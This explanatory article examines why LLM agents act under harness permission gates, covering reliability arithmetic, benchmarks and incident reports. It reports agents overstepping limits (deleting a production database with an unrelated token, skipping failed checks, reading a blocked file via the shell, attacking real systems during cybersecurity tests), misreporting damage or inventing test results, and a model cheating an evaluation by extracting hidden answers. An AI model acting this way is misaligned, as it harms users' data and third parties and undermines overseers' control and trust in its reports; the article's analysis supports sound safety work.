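# Why LLM agents are not trusted to execute actions unsupervised, and how that distrust shapes agent architecture

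## What an LLM agent does and who executes its actions

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent combines such a model with tools, which are functions that run a command, edit a file, query a database or send an email. The model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next action until the task is complete. The most familiar examples are coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, which write and test software on the programmer's computer. Other agents sort email or handle customer service requests.

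A user can ignore a bad answer from a chatbot, but an agent can delete the wrong folder before the user finds out. Most agent products therefore restrict unsupervised execution, in which an agent's actions run without a person or separate system checking them first.

There are four main causes of this distrust. An agent may make an error, such as mistaking a shared resource for one that only tests use. It may overreach by taking a step the user never permitted in order to serve the user's goal. It may be subject to prompt injection, following instructions that an attacker planted in a web page, file or tool output instead of the user's request. Finally, a model might pursue goals of its own. Anthropic said in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice, although it tests for it in every model it releases. The company's engineers add that blocking the action is the defence in all four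 cases. Much of agent design therefore concerns the short interval between the model's choice of an action and its execution.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a programmer starts a coding agent in a project folder and types "Delete the old test artifacts", meaning the logs, screenshots and reports from earlier test runs. Two pieces of software handle this request, the model and the harness. The model usually runs on the provider's servers. The harness is an ordinary program that prepares the model's input, executes its tool calls and enforces permissions. Product names can make the two easy to confuse. In the pairing that UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals* uses for its students, Claude Code is the harness and Claude Fable 5 is the model.

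The harness first assembles a prompt. In Codex, the prompt holds general instructions, a list of the available tools with their arguments, a note on permissions, the current folder and the user's message (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The model then returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is structured text naming a tool and its arguments.

A sensible first call would be `ls -l test-artifacts`, which lists the contents of the folder. The harness runs it and sends back the list. The model's second call might look like this, in the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out:

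```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_02",
  "name": "bash",
  "input": {
    "command": "find test-artifacts -type f -mtime +30 -delete"
  }
}
```

The command would delete every file in the folder that has been unchanged for more than 30 days. The user never mentioned 30 days; that was the model's interpretation of "old". No files have been deleted yet, because the call is only text.

The harness compares the call with its rules. Under the permission rules that Anthropic publishes for Claude Code, a plain `find` runs without an approval prompt because it only reads, but in Manual mode a `find` with `-delete` triggers one. The prompt shows the command with a short description and lets the user accept or refuse.

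If the user accepts, the harness runs the command under the user's own account, and the operating system applies the same permissions as if the user had typed it. Unless something else confines the agent, it can therefore reach the user's private documents and login keys as easily as the test artifacts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) points out that an agent may run hundreds of operations under the user's account in one session.

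The harness then puts the command's output into a second piece of structured text, labels it with the call's identifier, and sends it to the model along with the conversation so far. Here the output is empty, because `find` prints nothing when a deletion succeeds. The model may list the folder again to check. Eventually it writes a message such as "I deleted the artifacts older than 30 days", and the turn ends. Longer tasks repeat this cycle many times before the final message.

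The model's only evidence of what an action did is the text that comes back. In one case that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. The returned text also enters the same prompt as the user's instructions, so an attacker who controls a file or web page that the agent reads can insert text into that prompt.

### Proposing and executing

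*From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that a model "only proposes a tool call" and has no means of executing it, although people commonly say that the model "uses" the tool. Training on examples teaches the model when to write a call and in what form, but only the harness can carry out an action such as deleting a file. For developers who build their own agents, OpenAI's *Function calling* states that their application must execute each call and return the result.

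The division lets the harness enforce permissions outside the model. A user can write "never delete anything without asking" in the prompt, and the model will often comply, but nothing forces it to. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and in 56 of them the model had failed to follow an explicit instruction. In some of these, the instruction had dropped out of the model's input when the harness condensed a long session. People publish reports when something goes wrong, so these numbers do not give the rate of such failures in ordinary use. A rule in the harness does not depend on the model remembering or obeying it. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, instructions in the prompt influence what the model attempts, while permission rules determine what the program allows. When a user refuses a call and gives a reason, the harness passes the reason to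 the model, which can then propose something else. A refusal without a reason normally stops the turn.

This protection has gaps, and they follow from where the code runs:

- Some tools run on the provider's servers. Anthropic's *How tool use works* lists web search and code execution among them, and in the common case the developer sees these calls only after they have finished. The developer can leave such a tool switched off but has no opportunity to hold a single call.
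- Some tools come from third parties. Codex confines its own shell tool (the one that runs commands) in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks a command can reach. Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover tools from outside servers, which have to enforce limits of their own.
- A harness that checks a shell command sees its text and may know little about its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, a routine command for compiling a program. If the project includes a malicious component, the same command can read the user's login key, and the approval prompt will show only the routine command.

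### Supervision before, during and after an action

An approval gate is a point where the harness holds a proposed action until a person or another system allows it. A user can also let actions run, monitor them, and interrupt them if needed. In Claude Code, for instance, pressing Escape cancels the tool call in progress. Or the user can review the work once it is complete. Claude Code has a mode for this that lets the agent edit project files freely. Anthropic's *Permission modes* suggests that the programmer will inspect the changes afterwards.

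In the case of the test artifacts, an approval gate gives the programmer a chance to notice the 30-day limit, or a mistaken folder name, while the files still exist. Monitoring is of little use here because `find` can delete thousands of files before anyone can stop it; it suits a long job that goes wrong slowly. In a review afterward, the programmer will find that the files are missing and will need a copy to restore them.

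As users gain experience, they tend to move from approving each action to monitoring the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let every action through automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets the more frequent interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, and argues that effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, but not approving every action.

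The figures only partly support that argument. They count how often people stopped the agent, not how often they should have. Also, 17% of the interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive, which has little to do with safety. More importantly, being able to intervene helps only if the user can still stop the action or undo it.

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state with the means available at the time, and irreversible otherwise. The same command may be reversible in one folder and irreversible in another. A programmer who loses a source file can usually recover it from git, a system that stores past versions of a project. But programmers usually tell git to ignore generated files such as test artifacts. Recovering those would require a backup or a fresh run of the tests, and the log of a failure that occurred only once may be gone for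 good.

Harnesses can make more actions reversible. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that these copies do not help with remote systems such as databases and deployed services. Some effects have no technical remedy. The sender of an email cannot make the recipient forget it. Changing a leaked password limits further damage, but an attacker may already have used it. Irreversible actions appear to be rare (Anthropic estimates 0.8% of tool calls on its public API), but checking beforehand matters most for them.

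### From Auto-GPT to the coding agents of 2026

The choice between asking for approval and acting without it dates back to the first widely known LLM agents. A developer using the name Significant Gravitas posted Auto-GPT on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023, according to Digital Trends' *What is Auto-GPT*. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 and could set its own next steps without a new prompt each time. According to the project's description, it "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth", but by default it waited for the user's approval after each action. The usage instructions told the user to type `y` to authorise the next command, `y -N` to authorise the next N commands, or `n` to exit.

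A separate "continuous mode" removed the question. Auto-GPT's documentation advised against this mode and called it potentially dangerous. The original warning, which the LessWrong post *Auto-GPT* reproduces, said the program might run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorise".

The `y -N` option authorised N commands, whatever they turned out to be. Later harnesses let users authorise a type of command instead. When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the prompt includes an option to stop asking about commands that begin with those words. Choosing it lets the agent run tests without asking but doesn't change the rule for deletions.

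Most current agents make distinctions of this sort, running some actions freely and holding others. Zhong and colleagues compared the default rules that six harnesses applied to their built-in file tools in early 2026:

| Harness | Files inside the project | Files outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask before writing | Ask |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask before reading, deny writing |
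| OpenCode | Allow | Ask |
| Gemini CLI | Ask before writing | Deny |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask before writing | Deny |

All six products let the agent read project files without asking. Three also let it write to them without asking, and only Cursor treated files elsewhere on the computer the same way as project files. Shell commands follow separate rules, so the table does not fully describe how cautious each product is.

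Users can also adjust the degree of supervision. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can explore a project and propose changes but not edit source files. In manual mode, it asks before most edits, commands and network access. Another mode skips nearly all permission prompts, and Anthropic recommends it only in an isolated environment where the agent can do no damage.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that, in the spring of 2026, all 21 production systems it examined still relied on users to approve actions, write policies or configure limits. Routine approvals have begun to shift from users to models. In August 2026, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans in a mode where a second model reviews the agent's actions (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

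## How rare errors add up over many actions

An agent that chooses correctly 999 times in 1,000 is less reliable over a whole session than that figure suggests. One session can involve hundreds of actions, and a programmer who walks away from the computer needs all of them to be acceptable.

### The compounding calculation

If each action is correct with probability p and errors are independent, then n actions are all correct with probability pⁿ. For 500 actions at p = 0.999, this is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. Roughly two in five 500-action sessions would therefore contain at least one wrong action.

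| Correct per action | 10 actions | 100 actions | 500 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

When errors are rare, the chance of completing a session without one depends almost entirely on the average number of errors per session, n × (1 − p), where n is the number of actions and p is the chance that each one succeeds. If the average is one error, the chance of an error-free session is about 37%, whether the agent takes 100 actions at 99% reliability or 1,000 at 99.9%. An agent that takes on tasks ten times as long must therefore make a tenth as many errors per action to stay equally dependable.

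For an agent to have a 99% chance of completing 100 actions without an error, p must be the hundredth root of 0.99, which is about 99.99%, or one error in 10,000 actions. This is hard to demonstrate, because a tester would have to watch about 30,000 actions without seeing an error to be 95% confident that the agent is at least this accurate.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most tests score whole tasks, not single actions, but the same arithmetic applies when an agent repeats a task. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, which tests how well agents serve simulated customers. If an agent completes a task 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%, while its pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

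The higher figure is the relevant one when failed attempts do no harm. A programmer can have an agent write five versions of a function, run the tests on each and keep one that passes. But an airline whose agent handles five refunds needs all five to be right. An agent that acts directly on a user's files or accounts also has to get every action right.

Agents with the same average success rate can differ on both measures. Suppose one agent always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 60% chance of completing each task. Both score 60% on an ordinary benchmark, but the first has a pass^5 of 60% and the second only 8%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that the first agent is far more manageable, because its developers can find the tasks it fails and put safeguards around them.

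### Reliability across repeated runs

To see which kind of agent current models produce, this Princeton University team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 26 τ-bench tasks and GAIA's 165 web browsing and file handling tasks five times each. Where possible, the team turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools' data, or made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

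One measure of outcome consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five runs that all succeed or all fail score 1. An agent that approves the same refund request three times and denies it twice scores 0.04.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. An agent that tidies files might back up the originals before deleting them on one run, but try to back them up after deleting them on another. Overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy improved much more. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

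If an agent could recognise when it is likely to be wrong, a harness could catch some of its errors by sending only the doubtful actions to a person. Recent models' stated confidence is more accurate on average, but this filter also needs confidence to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A model that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is accurate on average, but its confidence can't be used to pick out the wrong answers. Newer models have generally become better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent did worse.

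These results may understate how reliable agents are now. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and both companies have since released stronger ones. The researchers also used a single harness for each benchmark instead of a product such as Claude Code or Codex. Finally, an agent loses points in the overall score if it reaches the right result by a different route each time, which many users would not mind.

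### Time horizons and finished projects

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five. Length here means the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent runs. METR fits a curve to each agent's results on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and reads both horizons from it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as of October 2026:

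| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens the horizon by a factor of roughly four to ten. A model with a longer 50% horizon may also be only slightly more reliable. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but nearly the same 80% horizon, although all these figures have wide uncertainty.

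Even 80% is far from the success rates in the compounding table. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending the fitted curve for Mythos Preview to 99% would give a horizon of three or four minutes, but this is a rough guess. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute tasks. The standard curve is therefore least reliable in the range where this guess falls.

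Time horizons have continued to grow. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The trend is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

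Cheating can distort the measurements much more. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR does not consider either figure robust. The lower figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, because an agent that breaks the rules to finish a task has not done what the user asked.

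The Remote Labor Index uses paid freelance projects in place of purpose-built tests and measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

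This is very fast progress, though the best agent still falls short on more than half of the projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees. Neither test measures how dangerous the agents are, since an agent may waste a client's time with a poor design without doing any other damage.

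### When errors are not independent

The formula pⁿ assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every action. In practice, they cluster, both across tasks and within a single session.

METR runs each task six times. If every run were an independent coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would produce six identical outcomes. On tasks close to its time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third and failed in every run on another third. Much of its unreliability came from particular tasks that it could not do, and running those again would not have helped.

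The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also suggests that the risk of error varies between tasks. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal error for every minute a task would take a human, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. In METR's figures, it is between a tenth and a quarter. The agent probably fails some short tasks every time and completes some long ones with little trouble.

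Within a session, agents notice and repair many of their errors. Metavert gives a common example of how errors compound, in which twenty steps that are each 95% reliable all succeed only 36% of the time. Agents that finish much longer tasks must either be more reliable at each step or recover from errors. If an agent makes one error in every 100 actions and repairs nine out of ten errors, one unrepaired error remains per 1,000 actions. Most models that Rabanser and colleagues tested recovered well from tool failures, completing nearly as many tasks with injected faults as without them.

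An agent can repair an error only if it notices the error and can reverse the effect. A failed tool call usually returns an error message, but a command that deletes the wrong folder returns the same empty output as one that deletes the right folder, so the agent may never find out. Runs in which the agent repairs its errors count as full successes, so a task's success rate can rise while the rate of wrong, irreversible actions stays the same.

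One wrong belief can also lead to many wrong actions. Suppose the agent from the earlier example takes "old test artifacts" to include the only log of a failure that the programmer is still investigating. It may delete the log, then the matching screenshots, then the entry in the project's notes that refers to them. Each step is consistent with the first mistake, so nothing prompts the agent to stop.

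At the same average error rate, clustered errors affect fewer sessions than independent errors but make the affected sessions much worse. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is wrong on average and each session has 100 actions. If errors are independent, about 10% of sessions contain a wrong action, usually just one. If errors instead come in runs of 20, each caused by one mistaken belief, only 0.5% of sessions are affected, but each of those contains 20 wrong actions.

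### Frequency and severity

The harm from a wrong action depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. By Anthropic's figure, 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible. If, for illustration, one call in 1,000 is wrong and irreversible calls are wrong as often as others, then one call in 125,000 is both wrong and irreversible (0.008 × 0.001). A user whose agent makes 100 calls a day would see such an error less than once every three years on average, while a provider handling ten million calls a day would see about 80 daily.

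This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that irreversible calls are no more error-prone than other calls. If they went wrong ten times as often, the same user would encounter an irreversible error about every four months. Error counts also don't reflect severity, since a badly worded email and a lost customer database each count as one error.

Rabanser and colleagues give the example of two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. When the first agent fails, it puts a file in the wrong subfolder, while the second has permanently deleted shared documents. To distinguish such agents, the researchers multiply how often an agent breaks a rule by how severe the violations are, with a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. On τ-bench, the newest models broke fewer rules than older ones, and high-severity violations were rare. Incorrect charges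 and refunds were the most common problem.

The Princeton team leaves safety out of its overall reliability score so that good average behaviour cannot hide a rare catastrophe. But its severity scale counts a high-severity violation only four times as much as a low one, even though a deleted database may do thousands of times more damage than a misplaced file. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are benign but some are catastrophic. A few events can then account for most of the harm, and a test of several hundred tasks may not include any of them. Aviation has a separate target for the worst outcomes, which in the United States is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

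### The case for more autonomy

Some companies argue that people restrict agents too much. Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes similar arguments from OpenAI and from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

Part of Anthropic's evidence is that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, while 99.9% of turns in Claude Code ended within about 42 minutes. Anthropic cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures how long a person would work and the second how long the agent runs. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so 42 minutes of an agent's work could correspond to several hours of a person's, and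 little of the gap between the figures would remain. The five-hour figure is also for tasks that the model fails about half the time.

The case for using an imperfect agent is stronger when someone can check or reverse its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a person could review their output before it took effect. In their view, an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They also consider the objection that models will become reliable once they are capable enough. They agree that a model that never failed would be reliable, but note that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

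A high average success rate can justify letting an agent edit and test code in an isolated copy of a project, where a failure mostly wastes time. Because the average doesn't measure how bad the failures will be, it can't justify letting the same agent email customers unchecked. Developers can, however, treat different actions differently. At Anthropic's estimated rate of irreversible calls, a harness that held only those calls would interrupt a 500-action session about four times. The harness would first have to recognise them, which can depend on whether a backup exists or who will receive a message.

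## Actions the user never authorised

A user's authorisation scope is the set of actions and targets that the user has permitted. Users state part of it and assume the rest. A programmer who tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches", meaning abandoned lines of development, may assume that the agent will touch only the copies on the programmer's own computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which an agent given this request listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them.

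Each step was technically sound, and the agent might have passed a benchmark that scored it on removing old branches. This is overreach, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour.

### Why tool use is hard to predict

A developer can list an agent's tools but not everything the agent might do with them, because a shell can run any program on the computer. Zhong and colleagues point out that a harness that blocks the `rm` command to prevent deletion would also have to block `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many other ways to delete a file. In several of the reports the team collected, a harness blocked an agent from reading a file with the built-in file tool, and the agent read it with the shell command `cat` instead.

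Small mistakes can also greatly increase how much an action affects. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the analysis of a session in which Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac files. The command was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three names are ordinary project folders, but the last is shorthand for the user's home folder. Zhong and colleagues found a case in which an agent tried to delete a file actually named `~`, failed to mark the character as literal, and deleted the home folder.

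A destructive command may contain no visible mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, according to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux (quoted in Willison, 2026), the model tried to change `$HOME`, the variable that holds the home folder's location, to point to a temporary folder, but made an "honest mistake" and deleted the real home folder. The users had typically given Codex full access, with neither a sandbox nor automatic review. Whether a command to delete `$HOME` is harmless or disastrous depends on the variable's value when the command runs, which someone reading the command cannot see.

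### Four causes, one dangerous action

Anthropic's threat model sorts dangerous actions by cause: overreach, honest mistakes, prompt injection and misalignment. Four more cases from its incident log show what the company wants to block:

| Situation | What the agent did | Why Anthropic would block it |
|---|---|---|
| The user said "cancel my job" | Searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it | The job might belong to someone else |
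| A login failed partway through a task | Searched settings and configuration files for other access tokens | The tokens might be for a different task |
| The agent wanted to share a script for debugging | Composed a command to post it on an outside service | The user might consider the script confidential |
| A check failed before a deployment | Tried again with an option that skips the check | The deployment could affect shared systems |

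In most of these cases, the agent had run into an obstacle or a gap in its instructions. It lacked a job number, a working login or a passing check, and supplied one itself. This kind of persistence also makes an agent useful, since a programmer does not want to hear about every failed command. Anthropic notes that this makes overreach tricky to catch. The agent's reasoning looks like ordinary problem-solving, with no sign of hostility, but it continues past a limit that often nobody wrote down.

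An agent makes an honest mistake when it is wrong about what an action will affect. Better information would prevent that, whereas an agent that overreaches may know exactly what its command will do. Either can lead to the same action. The agent that tried to delete remote branches may have thought the user wanted them gone, or it may not have realised that other people relied on them.

Prompt injection involves an attacker, and misalignment in the strict sense involves an agent pursuing its own goal. Anthropic tuned its automated reviewer to catch overreach and honest mistakes because it had specific examples of them from internal testing.

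### What 290 public reports contain

Zhong and colleagues assembled the broadest collection of such cases outside the companies, with 290 reports dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, where users report software faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The team excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

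The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports in the collection as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits that demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand to develop these categories, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

They assigned causes to the model, the harness and the user. One report can have several causes, so the counts overlap:

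| Role | Reports | Problems within that role |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), unfollowed instructions (56), prompt injection (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Failed guardrails (147), permission rules too rigid for the task (130) |
| User | 105 | Approving everything automatically (80), approving a prompt that did not reveal the effects (31) |

In 50 of the 130 wrong actions, the model understood the task but went beyond it. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. In 76 reports, the model pursued a different goal from the user's, for example by deleting files it should have archived. In 27, it used a tool incorrectly, as with the file named `~`.

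The harness appears in three quarters of the reports, more often than the model, but this doesn't mean it is less reliable. Its job is to stop bad actions, so almost any harmful action that gets through can also count as a harness failure. The 83 weakness reports probably raise its share further, since they often describe a gap in a guardrail.

Of the 207 incidents and exploits, 44% involved overwriting or otherwise changing files, 39% involved deletion and 17% involved leaked secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder. Among cases with known recoverability, 40% were unrecoverable, with total data loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%. Another 29% took the user substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse.

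In cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in the remaining 11%, such as invented test results or recovery steps that did not exist. A harness that relied on the agent to report its own accidents would therefore have missed most of them.

These percentages are not failure rates, and they may also misrepresent the mix of failures. Users have little reason to publicly report an accident that the agent noticed and repaired, or one that a single git command reversed, so the 68% and 40% figures are probably too high for accidents in general. Silent leaks are likely to be under-reported. Security researchers wrote the reports in the 8% of cases where the affected user never noticed the harm.

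The counts cannot be used to rank products either. Claude Code appears in 97 reports, Codex in 61 and Cursor in 37, but the products differ in how many people use them and where those people post complaints. Some users also blame the wrong software. One developer accused Claude Code of repeatedly discarding unsaved changes to a project, then traced the fault to a separate tool they had built.

### The PocketOS deletion

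PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is a copy of a system for trying out changes. The founder tells what followed (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*):

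1. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and chose to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.
2. It looked for an access token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It sent Railway one deletion request with that token. Railway asked for no confirmation.
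4. The volume held the live customer database. The database and the backups on the same volume disappeared in nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The data was later recovered, but Crane's widely read post appeared before anyone knew it could be. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Railway had kept separate disaster backups, and its chief executive said staff restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane.

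The two companies disagree about whether customers could restrict Railway's tokens. Crane wrote that the tokens had no restrictions on operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. The token in this case had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. Railway's reply does not answer Crane's complaint about operations, because limiting a token to a project does not limit it to managing domains.

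Neither account disputes that the agent exceeded its task. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and it used a credential that its owner had created for another purpose. The agent in Anthropic's log did much the same when it went looking for tokens after a failed login. The deleting agent also seems to have made an honest mistake about what the deletion would affect. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected and had not checked.

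This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weaker evidence than the record of commands. A model writes such an explanation afterwards from the text of the conversation, and it may not describe what led to the action. The agent also quoted a rule in its instructions against running destructive git commands unless the user requested them. The wording of that rule did not cover the request to Railway, which was not a git command, although its purpose plainly did.

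### The 48,000 deleted files

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* treats the story as an allegation. The published accounts include no statement from Anthropic and no independent examination of the computer.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) gives the fullest account of the cause. The developer wanted the agent to repair software for analysing historical stock-option data. The agent was to copy the files it needed, then correct and test the copies, without touching the originals. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last involved rebuilding a test environment that the developer called the mirror.

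The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to folders elsewhere. These pointed to the developer's live files. When the agent cleared out the mirror, it followed the junctions as if they were ordinary folders and deleted about 55,550 files, of which roughly 7,300 were meant to be deleted. Git could not restore the rest because the agent had also deleted the stored copies git relies on. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* notes that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup.

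If the account is accurate, the agent made an honest mistake and did not overreach. The user had asked the agent to rebuild the mirror, and clearing it was a reasonable part of the job, but the agent lacked one fact about the folders. It reported the damage at once, telling the developer to stop and read its message, but by then it had been deleting live files at nearly 500 a second.

An earlier loss may also have happened because an agent was missing a fact. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a new website with Claude Code when the agent began destroying the live environment of his site, including a database with years of course records. Ferreira, writing for Tom's Hardware, faults the broad permissions Grigorev granted and the assumption that the agent would understand what the existence of a second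 website meant.

### Models that attacked real systems during tests

Companies that test agents keep the transcripts, including those of uneventful runs, so a search can show how often something went wrong. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

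The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on released versions. One model reached a live database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets (Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*).

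The technology news site TechSpot reports that the three incidents spanned six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident from transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found no further case of similar or greater severity. METR is conducting an independent investigation, with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff.

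The models had permission to attack simulated targets, so the early steps of each attack were authorised. But Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, and it judged this behaviour misaligned. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names two underlying problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

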